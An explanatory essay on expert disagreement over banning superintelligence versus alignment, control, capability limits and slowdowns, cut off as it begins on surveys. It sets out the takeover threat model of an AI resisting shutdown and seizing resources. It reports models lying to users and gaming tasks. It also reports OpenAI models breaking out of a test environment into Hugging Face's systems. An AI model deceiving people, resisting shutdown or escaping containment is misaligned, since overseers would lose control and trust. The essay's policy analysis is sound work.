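# Do experts agree on prohibiting superintelligence? The ban compared with other strategies against AI extinction risk

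## The strategies and what agreement among experts would mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though several leading AI companies say they intend to. Definitions vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term for AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, while others reserve it for a system that surpasses all of humanity combined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do.

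Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Many surveys and papers combine it with permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, so their figures can be higher than those for extinction alone. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) explicitly combine the two in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* because they consider both irreversible and similar in magnitude.

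Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction from AI seriously but disagree about what to do. The most drastic widely discussed proposal is a legal ban on building superintelligence. Whether experts agree on a ban depends heavily on what they are comparing it with and on what counts as agreement.

The argument that superintelligence could cause extinction starts with how AI systems are made. An automated training process, rather than code written line by line, determines a system's behaviour by setting billions of numerical weights. Nobody can read a goal off those weights or put a chosen goal in by hand. Systems trained this way are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. If one became far more capable than people while its goal was wrong, it would have reason to acquire energy, computing hardware and freedom from interference, which help with nearly any goal, and to stop people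 from switching it off. People would lose that contest because the system would be better at cognitive tasks such as planning and persuasion. They might die because the system treated them as a threat or because it took the resources they live on.

Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement" school, whose members expect AI to take over much human work without ever becoming able to overthrow anyone. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts the danger but attributes it to the power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. On his view, making a superintelligence do exactly what its owner wants would not remove much of the danger.

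### Five strategies

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control from motivation selection, a distinction that underlies much of the later debate. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes capability control as limiting what a system can do, so that it poses no threat regardless of its motives, and motivation selection as giving it motives that make it safe even when it could do harm. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* lists the main capability control techniques as boxing (confining the system), incentives, stunting (keeping it less able than it could be) and tripwires (tests that shut it down at signs of danger).

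Motivation selection came in four versions. Engineers could write rules directly into the machine, give it modest aims within a narrow domain, give it a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection, or enhance a human mind whose motives are already decent. Danaher illustrates the problem with written rules using a robot that is told to let no human come to harm and so puts everyone into an induced coma. Today's developers could hardly write such rules into a system's weights anyway.

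Alignment developed from motivation selection. Developers look for training methods and tests that make a system's goals and behaviour match what they, or humanity, intend. Governments can let development continue, perhaps funding the research or requiring evidence of success. This strategy prevents extinction only if someone finds a working method before the first superintelligence is built, the method works at a level of capability where nobody has been able to test it, and every developer who reaches that level uses it. Scher and colleagues doubt that these conditions will be met because developers have not yet solved easier problems. Users can still talk current models out of their safeguards, and the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite training meant to prevent this. Many people at the leading laboratories are more hopeful. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief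 scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the companies' plans could work, though Tom Reed's account of their June 2026 interview reports the worry that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

Control is meant to limit the harm an AI system can do if alignment has failed. Developers monitor the system, contain it and restrict its permissions, and governments might require such safeguards and inspect them. Safeguards strong enough to hold a superintelligence would be hard to build. Amadori and colleagues report that virtually all experts who expect superintelligence soon think an unaligned one would outmanoeuvre any attempt to hold it. Control therefore makes most sense for AI at or near human level, which developers could then use for alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this plan an irresponsible gamble, because such early systems might be neither trustworthy nor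 containable, or might be too weak to solve alignment in time.

Capability restriction limits what a whole industry's AI systems can do, much as stunting limits a single machine. Governments ban certain abilities, or the inputs that produce them, such as very large training runs or the use of AI to automate AI research. Developers can still build and sell anything within those limits. The strategy works only if dangerous abilities depend on things that inspectors can observe and count. Computing power is the usual candidate because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and researchers have no reliable way to predict when a given ability will appear.

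A slowdown means continuing development at a deliberately reduced speed, with superintelligence still a possible end point, whereas a pause temporarily stops work on the most capable systems. In a slowdown, developers would spend longer testing each generation before training the next, and governments would ensure that competitors did not simply overtake the cautious ones. Governments would find this hard to do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

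A ban goes further by making it illegal to develop superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), for example, calls for a prohibition that would end only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Developers would have to give up trying to build superintelligence. Governments would have to set a legal limit well short of superintelligence, detect violations and persuade or compel nearly every other country to do the same, possibly for decades.

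Both a slowdown and a temporary ban also depend on the extra time making AI safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has tried to work out how much waiting is worth. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If a successful superintelligence cured ageing, he supposes, they might have 1,400. With x as the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

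(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result leans heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would put the limit at one in three.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research proceeds, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. In this version, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. It is longest when safety research moves at a moderate-to-slow pace, because very fast research soon leaves nothing to wait for and waiting achieves little if research barely moves. If the initial risk is extreme and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. For many settings, Bostrom prefers moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

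Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves the analysis of future generations for later work. Anyone who gives weight to those generations would see extinction as a much greater loss. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Two experts could also give the same estimate of the danger and still want opposite policies. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and would justify a halt, but on Bostrom's simplest model, launching at once beats never launching even at risks far above 10%.

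The five strategies can be combined. A ban may be intended to give researchers time to work on alignment, and governments may enforce it through capability restriction. MIRI's draft treaty combines all three, with limits on computing power and research that stay in force until, among other things, researchers agree on how to align a superintelligence. Control can protect people from the systems that exist during a slowdown. If experts must choose between "alignment" and "a ban" in a survey, those who want a ban now and alignment later may therefore give different answers even though they agree. There are also strategies beyond these five. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, promotes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competition between states, and other writers favour a single international project or a race that the more responsible side wins.

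### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have never looked closely at the arguments about extinction. Specialists in extinction risk have, but people tend to enter that field because they already find the danger credible. This creates a selection effect, in which the people who answer differ from the group they are taken to represent. Laboratory staff see the most capable systems before anyone else, and their pay and careers depend on building the next one. Policy specialists understand the inspections, sanctions and treaties that a ban would depend on, but may have no independent view on how hard alignment is.

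None of these groups has all the relevant knowledge, and their members expect different futures. Amadori and colleagues (two of the four work for ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition) sort expert opinion into three doctrines. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to keep control of it and overpower everyone else, which is a reason to get there first or to stop rivals. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control, which is a reason to stop or to solve alignment in time. Those who hold the replacement doctrine see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, and consider drastic restrictions on it needless and provocative. A poll that draws mainly on one camp will therefore show support for the policy that camp prefers.

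Relying on eminent researchers would not settle the matter either, because they disagree too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In the list of personal estimates that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, Hinton puts the chance of extinction through loss of control at 50% and LeCun puts it at 0%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10–25%, but his figure also covers deliberate misuse.

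### Three kinds of agreement

Experts have first-choice agreement if most of them rank the same strategy first. People usually mean this when they say that a field "backs" something. Acceptance is a weaker form of agreement, in which most experts would support or tolerate the strategy even if they prefer another. Common knowledge is a separate matter of whether experts know what the others think, and know that the others know it too.

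Counting experts' favourite strategies can give a very different result from counting the strategies they could accept. In an invented example, 100 experts each name one favourite strategy and then mark every strategy they could accept. Alignment and control are a single option because developers usually plan to use them together.

| Strategy | First choice of | Acceptable to |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with control | 40 | 55 |
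| Ban | 25 | 60 |
| Slowdown | 20 | 75 |
| Capability restriction | 15 | 65 |

Alignment with control gets the most first choices, although 60 of the 100 people prefer another option. But it gets the fewest acceptances, while the slowdown, the first choice of only 20 people, gets the most. Because a majority accepts each of the four options, a campaigner could truthfully say that most experts accept a ban, and an AI company could just as truthfully say that most experts accept its plan to align and control what it builds. If the rule were acceptance by two thirds, only the slowdown would pass.

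A run-off between the two most popular first choices, a ban and alignment with control, would depend on the 35 experts whose first choice is a slowdown or capability restriction, and the totals don't show how they would vote. If all 35 accept a ban and none accept alignment with control, the ban wins 60 to 40. If all 35 reject the ban and 15 of them accept alignment with control, the ban gets at most 45 votes and loses. To predict the result, a pollster would need each expert's full ranking, or at least the set of strategies each expert accepts.

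Combined strategies raise the same problem, because a majority can accept each part without a majority accepting the combination. For example, governments could enforce a ban through capability restriction. Sixty of the 100 experts accept the ban and 65 accept the restriction, but as few as 25 might accept both.

The choice of group matters here too. Suppose that 30 of the 40 who put alignment with control first work at AI laboratories, and that nobody else in the sample does. Excluding laboratory staff because they have a financial interest would reduce alignment with control from 40 first choices in 100 to 10 in 70. The ban would then lead with 25, even though nobody had changed their mind.

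Without common knowledge, each of the 75 who would accept a slowdown might believe that most colleagues would refuse one. Then nobody proposes it for fear of standing alone, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. Publishing the table could change what these people are willing to say, even if it changed nobody's opinion.

Acceptance is the easiest of the three to reach because people can accept the same measure for different reasons. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes an "off switch", the ability to monitor AI development and halt it if necessary, and argues that states could build one without first agreeing that a halt is needed. Someone worried about terrorism could want it as much as someone worried about extinction. They would agree on having the option to halt, but would still disagree on whether to use it.

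### Two statements from 2023

Experts signed two public appeals in the spring of 2023. One was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories did not pause.

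On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement. Its main clause reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the rest puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories from the field. Far more people signed the March letter, but anyone could sign that one on a web page, whereas the organisers in May confirmed each name by email or personal contact. The range of the signatories mattered more than their number. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but Meta's leaders did not.

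Bengio and Russell, who had asked for a pause in March, appeared in May on the same list as the executives whose training runs they had wanted to pause. The sentence they all signed named a danger but no remedy, so a signatory could go on to favour a ban, a slowdown or a faster alignment programme at his own company without contradicting it. It also required nothing of the companies, and the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked whether it was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is more plausible for the executives than for the university professors, who had no product to sell.

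The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had a limited stated aim, which was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, and it largely succeeded. After May 2023, a researcher who worried about extinction could see that some of the most cited people in the field worried too. But readers could not tell from the list of names which remedies those people would accept.

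## The 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, and the experts who oppose it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until the public strongly supports the project. The demand is one sentence long, but legislators would have to resolve an open question in each clause.

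The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so a company that trained one would break the law even if it kept the system secure and never released it. The preamble's definition covers only AI that is superior at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a program that could only predict protein shapes would stay legal, even if it did so better than any human. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release for the launch (the Institute's website now dates it March 2026), used a looser definition, AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system that outdid everyone at mathematics, law and programming but could not run a company might be legal under the first definition and illegal under the second. Hardin also wrote that the signatories wanted controllable AI tools rather than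 slower AI development, which distinguishes the statement from the 2023 pause letter.

The first condition for lifting the prohibition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will be* built safely, so they would have to predict how developers will behave as well as find that a safe method exists. The signatories did not name a body to judge this, or say how many scientists, from which disciplines, would make a consensus broad. For the second condition, public buy-in, they did not say which country's public must agree or how to measure its support. Consent that developers won by advertising might technically satisfy this condition. In *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, recalling that he heard at the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would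 not let it build the technology.

Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said in the press release, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers say it could cause human extinction. In the same release, Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it". These descriptions are closer than they sound, because a licensing rule that no applicant can yet satisfy initially has the same effect as a ban that can later be lifted. But Russell's description omits the second condition, public support, which is separate from safety. The prohibition would stand if the public didn't want superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that it was harmless.

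### Who signed, and why

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell were the best-known AI researchers to sign. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch. By late July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

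The Institute gives no breakdown by profession, so the number of AI researchers among the 71,390 is unknown. Even an exact number would be weak evidence of opinion in the field, because researchers who opposed the statement had no way to vote against it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both this statement and the 2023 extinction statement, so some of the people who were worried in 2023 would also accept a prohibition. Surveys are needed to find out how many of the others would.

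Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement, but none was among the names that the organisers publicised in 2025. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the new letter was aimed squarely at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. An executive who signed would have been asking governments to outlaw his own company's stated goal. Their absence is therefore weak evidence about what they believe, though it does show that agreement on the danger in 2023 did not extend to agreement on a prohibition.

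Those who did sign had different reasons. Tegmark, who talked to many of the first signatories, said Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, whether a foreign power or a machine overthrew the government. Others feared that superintelligence would leave American workers dependent on handouts. Religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity, and some asked why they should support people who were building a new god.

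The signatories agree that governments should start by prohibiting superintelligence, but they would probably disagree about when to lift the prohibition. If researchers proved they could control a superintelligence, that would resolve Mullen's worry but not the concern about workers losing their jobs or the religious objection. Bengio spoke in the press release of working out how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence unnecessary. Bengio seems to see the prohibition as temporary, whereas Fry might be content for it to be permanent. The signatures therefore show that people accept a prohibition, but are little evidence that it is their first choice. Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, signed although he would have written a different statement.

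The coalition has since gone beyond the one-sentence statement of 2025. In March 2026 Bannon, Beck, Russell and Bengio joined trade unions and faith groups in endorsing a declaration of 34 principles, which Tegmark helped to coordinate. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* lists principles including a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, mandatory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. People with very different motives can evidently agree on particular laws. But labelling AI-generated content does nothing to prevent extinction, and agreeing on more demands does not mean the signatories agree on how the danger would end.

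### Could scientists ever agree that it is safe?

Some critics think the prohibition is a permanent ban presented as a conditional one. According to DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, neither condition can be cleanly met, so the prohibition would last until somebody persuaded people to relax it without the conditions being cleanly met. The debate would then be about whether superintelligence is good for humanity at all.

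Much depends on what scientists would have to agree about. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. If safety means a guarantee of that kind, the critics are right. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, concedes that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and says that people would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most technologies. A government could specify that level in advance. Tegmark gives the example of nuclear power, where he says a company must calculate that the chance of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start to build.

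Scientists can also reach a consensus despite some dissent. Yann LeCun already puts the extinction risk at zero and Yampolskiy may never be satisfied, so the outcome would depend on the threshold for agreement rather than on either of them. If nine scientists in ten had to agree, a bloc of 11% could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, but under a two-thirds rule it could not.

The harder problem is getting evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that researchers can't learn this by speculation and must build at least large parts of one in a constrained setting, which the prohibition would forbid. They could still legally test their methods on weaker systems, but they would need a theory that explained why the results carry over to a stronger one. Consensus of that sort is possible in principle. Before the first nuclear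 test, physicists convinced themselves by calculation that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But they had well-tested equations, and nobody has anything comparable for a trained AI system. The evidence therefore doesn't show that consensus will never come, though it seems likely to take a long time. Signatories who fear extinction can accept a long wait, but Bostrom's model includes the deaths from old age in the meantime as a harm of waiting.

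### Tegmark and Ball on whether a law could define it

Tegmark and Ball debated in November 2025, and Shapira published the full transcript in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years.

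His first objection was that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence. He asked his audience to imagine a future model, GPT-7, that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of science into a decade or less, sped up AI research, and reasoned about law and wrote code better than anyone alive. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it inherently dangerous, but many plausible definitions of superintelligence would cover it. He predicted that legislators would look at the current model, permit the next one and forbid the one after that because it sounded frightening.

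Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. A regulator would list the harms that society refuses to accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and a company would have to show independent experts that its system was very unlikely to cause them. The company could choose its own methods and definitions. He added that the statement was deliberately vague. People agreed on some kind of ban on child pornography before anyone had settled the age limit or defined pornography, and that agreement created the political will to work out the details.

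Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban. He also doubted that licensing would work. Aviation regulators certify turbines, alloys and procedures against known technical standards, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. A general-purpose AI system has no comparable parts with known ways of failing. A regulator with authority over something so general would also attract everyone whom AI threatens, including professions that wanted to keep their jobs, so a rule meant to prevent catastrophe could end up being used to block competition. He would rather regulate physical chokepoints, for example by making companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders for pathogens, and let general standards for AI models develop from experience over a decade or more.

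Tegmark had the stronger argument about learning from experience. Societies learned to make cars safe by letting people drive them and counting the deaths, and he accepted that this was the right way to regulate most technologies. But it fails for any technology where a single mistake is unacceptable, which is why he may not start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be. Ball had said that a company that releases a dangerous system already faces lawsuits. When Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone were dead, Ball agreed that liability does not help in that case and that extreme risks are a classic reason for public policy beyond the courts, but he thought this particular risk was very small.

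Safety standards could achieve the same result as the prohibition if they applied early enough. Tegmark said he would be happy to begin with a light requirement that companies make a good quantitative case, before launch, that a system will not overthrow the US government. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals might escape during training or testing, before that check took place. The nuclear example is stricter because the operator needs permission to build. A similar standard for AI would match the statement's ban on development, but it would also raise Ball's question of how to demonstrate the safety of a machine that does not exist yet. Standards also leave out public consent, so a regulator's panel of experts could approve a superintelligence that most people did not want.

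By the end, Ball and Tegmark were not far apart on near-term policy. Ball said he would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not be particularly concerned about the outcome, as he expected a vote of nine to nil for release. Depending on the specifics, he was open to having laboratories make guarantees about how their models perform in tests. He also remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself, which was fair, since Tegmark had mostly defended licensing.

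Ball and Tegmark did disagree about rival countries. Ball thought the United States would lose a lot by slowing down while others did not. Tegmark replied that there are two races. One is for economic and military strength, which a country wins with tools it can control. The other is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called a suicide race. He doubted that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build something that could overthrow it. His evidence was partly second-hand, a story from Elon Musk about a 2023 meeting with Chinese officials.

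### Miotti and Kaplan on the danger and the benefits

Ball accepted that the danger was possible and argued about law. In the summer of 2026 another critic denied the danger, in reply to Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti had argued in the magazine Persuasion in June that an international prohibition is the only solution, for two reasons. First, developers do not understand the systems they train (he quotes Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models), and research on control is falling further behind capabilities. Second, even if one scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop a different company or country from going ahead without the solution. The second reason is more interesting for comparing strategies because it would still apply after a breakthrough in alignment.

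Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, replied in July with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He wrote that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so it makes no sense to speak of machines overtaking people on a single scale. He also argued that programs have helped to write other programs since the first programming languages, and that improvement always levels off. A web browser, in his example, can keep getting faster but will never fetch a page before the user asks for it. Kaplan added that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, so a superintelligence, if someone built one, would wait for input.

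One of the magazine's readers made the obvious reply to the first point, that AI systems keep getting better at programming, mathematics and writing, whatever anyone calls it. The second point shows that improvement has a limit, but not that the limit is near human ability. On goals, Kaplan says that if a system does something its users didn't intend, that is a bug, which is quite different from a machine having aims of its own. He concedes more than he seems to notice, because the argument for extinction risk requires only such a bug in a system too capable for anyone to correct, not a machine that chooses its own aims.

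Kaplan's own example illustrates the difficulty. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Kaplan stresses that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and told the models to pursue advanced attacks, and that they finished their task and reported the results instead of running away. But OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company. They did so because it helped with the task, which is the behaviour that worries people like Miotti.

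Kaplan's other objection was that a ban would give up the benefits of AI. He argued that AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a universal vaccine. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, and he thinks self-driving vehicles could cut that number by 80 to 90%. Researchers across Stanford tell him that AI is transforming their fields. These benefits are large, but most of them come from systems that the statement wouldn't prohibit. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark had named autonomous vehicles and protein folding as examples of the controllable tools he wanted more of. The only benefits that a narrow ban would certainly give up are those that require superintelligence, such as the cure for ageing that Bostrom imagines. Kaplan can hardly count those, since he doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive.

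His answer returns to Ball's argument. He argues that no test separates current systems from superintelligent ones, or ordinary research from research that leads to superintelligence, so the only effective ban would stop all of it and withdraw today's leading models from the market. If he is right, a ban would threaten the vaccines and the safer roads after all. Miotti did not say in his article where the legal line would run, but he described how states could watch for violations. He wrote that a few firms in friendly countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and that satellites can see the largest data centres. Kaplan objected that a data centre might just as well be streaming films or processing Amazon orders. An inspector inside the building might be able to tell the difference even though a satellite photograph can't show it, so the objection counts more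 against monitoring from a distance than against monitoring in general.

### Who would hold the power

Another objection is that even if a ban might work, the institution enforcing it could be dangerous. Ball reasoned that if proving superintelligence safe requires research that the law forbids, the law must exempt some approved group. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments. His nightmare is a tyranny in which a few people control the decisive tool of violence, a protected middle class lives off its legal privileges, and everyone else has very little power over their lives. He thought that many forms of regulation, including licensing, would make this more likely.

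This explains a remark of Ball's that puzzled supporters of the statement. He said he would have kept silent if the text had read that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and that the "until proven safe" part worried him. Kokotajlo had assumed that the exit clause was a concession to people like Ball. But a permanent ban needs no privileged group of researchers, whereas a temporary one may. Exempting such a group would make the first condition attainable, but it would also create the monopoly.

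The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a ban, questioned Ball's assumptions about what form it would take and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Another supporter in the same exchange observed that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power. Miotti's proposal would also avoid concentrating power, at least on paper. Each country would police its own territory, and members would respond to violations with export controls and sanctions, so no world body would own the technology.

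The alternative to a ban may concentrate power too. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence could subvert the government above them, and that a single engineer with a hidden back door might be enough for a sudden coup. In the longer version of their paper, they quote Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Ball's objection is strongest against a ban that includes a secret or exclusive research programme, and much weaker against a ban without one. If the alternative is a race that somebody wins, his objection supports a ban.

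### Facts, forecasts and values

Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments keep regulating AI as little as they do now. Ball put the chance that AI systems take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. The estimates are for slightly different events, but they are so far apart that the two men could have the same values and still disagree about a ban.

A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if no law stops it, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of a ban, in benefits forgone and freedoms restricted. If the ban would remove the risk completely, it is worth having when

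*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose both men agree that the loss from a ban, *C*, would be 1% of the loss from extinction. The ban is then worth it at Tegmark's *p* of 90%, but at Ball's 0.01%, *C* is a hundred times too high. They would reach the same verdict only if both thought *C* was less than 0.01% of the loss from extinction, or more than 90% of it. Ball would also include the risk of tyranny in *C*, which moves him further from supporting a ban even if he and Tegmark care about the same things.

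Most public argument about extinction risk seems to have this structure. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used a group of language models to break each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and to label each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then paired each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that the two arguments contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. In those contradictory pairs, they looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers resolved all the others.

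| Type of premise | Share of the premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Causal beliefs and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the root disagreements, a much larger share than they had of the discussion. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether good AI systems could repair the damage done by bad ones. Amadori and colleagues also trace the split between their dominance and extinction camps to different forecasts of whether someone will solve alignment in time.

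Miotti and Kaplan fit the pattern too. Both wrote about Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026 because of its ability to attack computer systems. Miotti quoted the head of the National Security Agency, who said that Mythos had broken into almost all the agency's classified systems within hours. Kaplan accepted that it had found many flaws, but suspected that the thousands reported were fewer bugs showing up in different ways, and thought Mythos could probably patch them almost as fast as it found them. They disagreed partly about the number of flaws, but mostly about where such models lead.

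These results are limited because the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of AI experts, and the language models had to infer over 40% of the value premises, which the speakers never stated. Koçak and colleagues do point to an independent project in which opposing experts argued with each other for months, and it also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts. A more important limit here is that the guests were arguing about whether AI is dangerous, and a ban raises further questions. Definitions explain little of the disagreement in the table, but they were Ball's main complaint because he was thinking about a statute. Values also matter more in the debate over a ban. Bostrom disagrees with Scher and colleagues about how much risk of extinction is worth running, and the religious signatories would object to a superintelligence at any level of risk.

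If the disagreement comes mostly from different forecasts and causal beliefs, evidence could move people towards agreeing on how great the danger is, whether high or low. Evidence would do less to settle the choice between a ban and its alternatives, which also depends on views about government power and about how to weigh the interests of people alive today against those of future generations.

### Opposing a ban on something impossible

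Laws can ban things that don't yet exist, despite the line in Kaplan's article that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Many countries outlaw human reproductive cloning, which nobody is known to have carried out. It is also unclear why anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible should mind a ban on it, since a perfectly drawn ban would never apply to anything. Mowshowitz makes this point about the statement's loudest critics. Several of them expect no superintelligence within the next few years, and any reasonable version of the prohibition would leave AI development more or less untouched during that time. He mentions Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who called the statement a "Stop AI" letter although he does not expect even AGI any time soon.

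Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still have good reasons to oppose a ban. Legislators who can't draw the line perfectly will draw it early, and the law will then prohibit real products. Inspections and export controls also require public money and restrict liberty, whether or not superintelligence can exist. The sceptic expects no benefit from a ban, so even a small drawback is reason enough to oppose it. But this reasoning requires near certainty that superintelligence is impossible. Koçak and colleagues found ten guests who argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a claim about timing. Someone who holds that view might think a ban premature, but has no grounds to call it permanently pointless.

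Disbelief in superintelligence can even be a reason for restraint. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the eccentric way a small group of companies is pursuing something he calls a fairy tale. He wants them to stop pursuing it so that useful AI can develop with less collateral damage. On that narrow point he is closer to Miotti than Ball is, although Ball thinks superintelligence is probably coming.

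## Surveys of AI researchers in general

Unlike lists of signatures, surveys can count opponents as well as supporters, because the organisers choose a group in advance and ask everyone in it the same questions. Since 2023, several teams have surveyed people who had published research on AI, whether or not they had worked on extinction risk. They mostly asked how dangerous AI is, what worries researchers about it and how fast it should advance. The answers are usually only weak evidence of whether researchers support a ban.

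### AI Impacts' survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers periodically since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it contacted people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of respondents.

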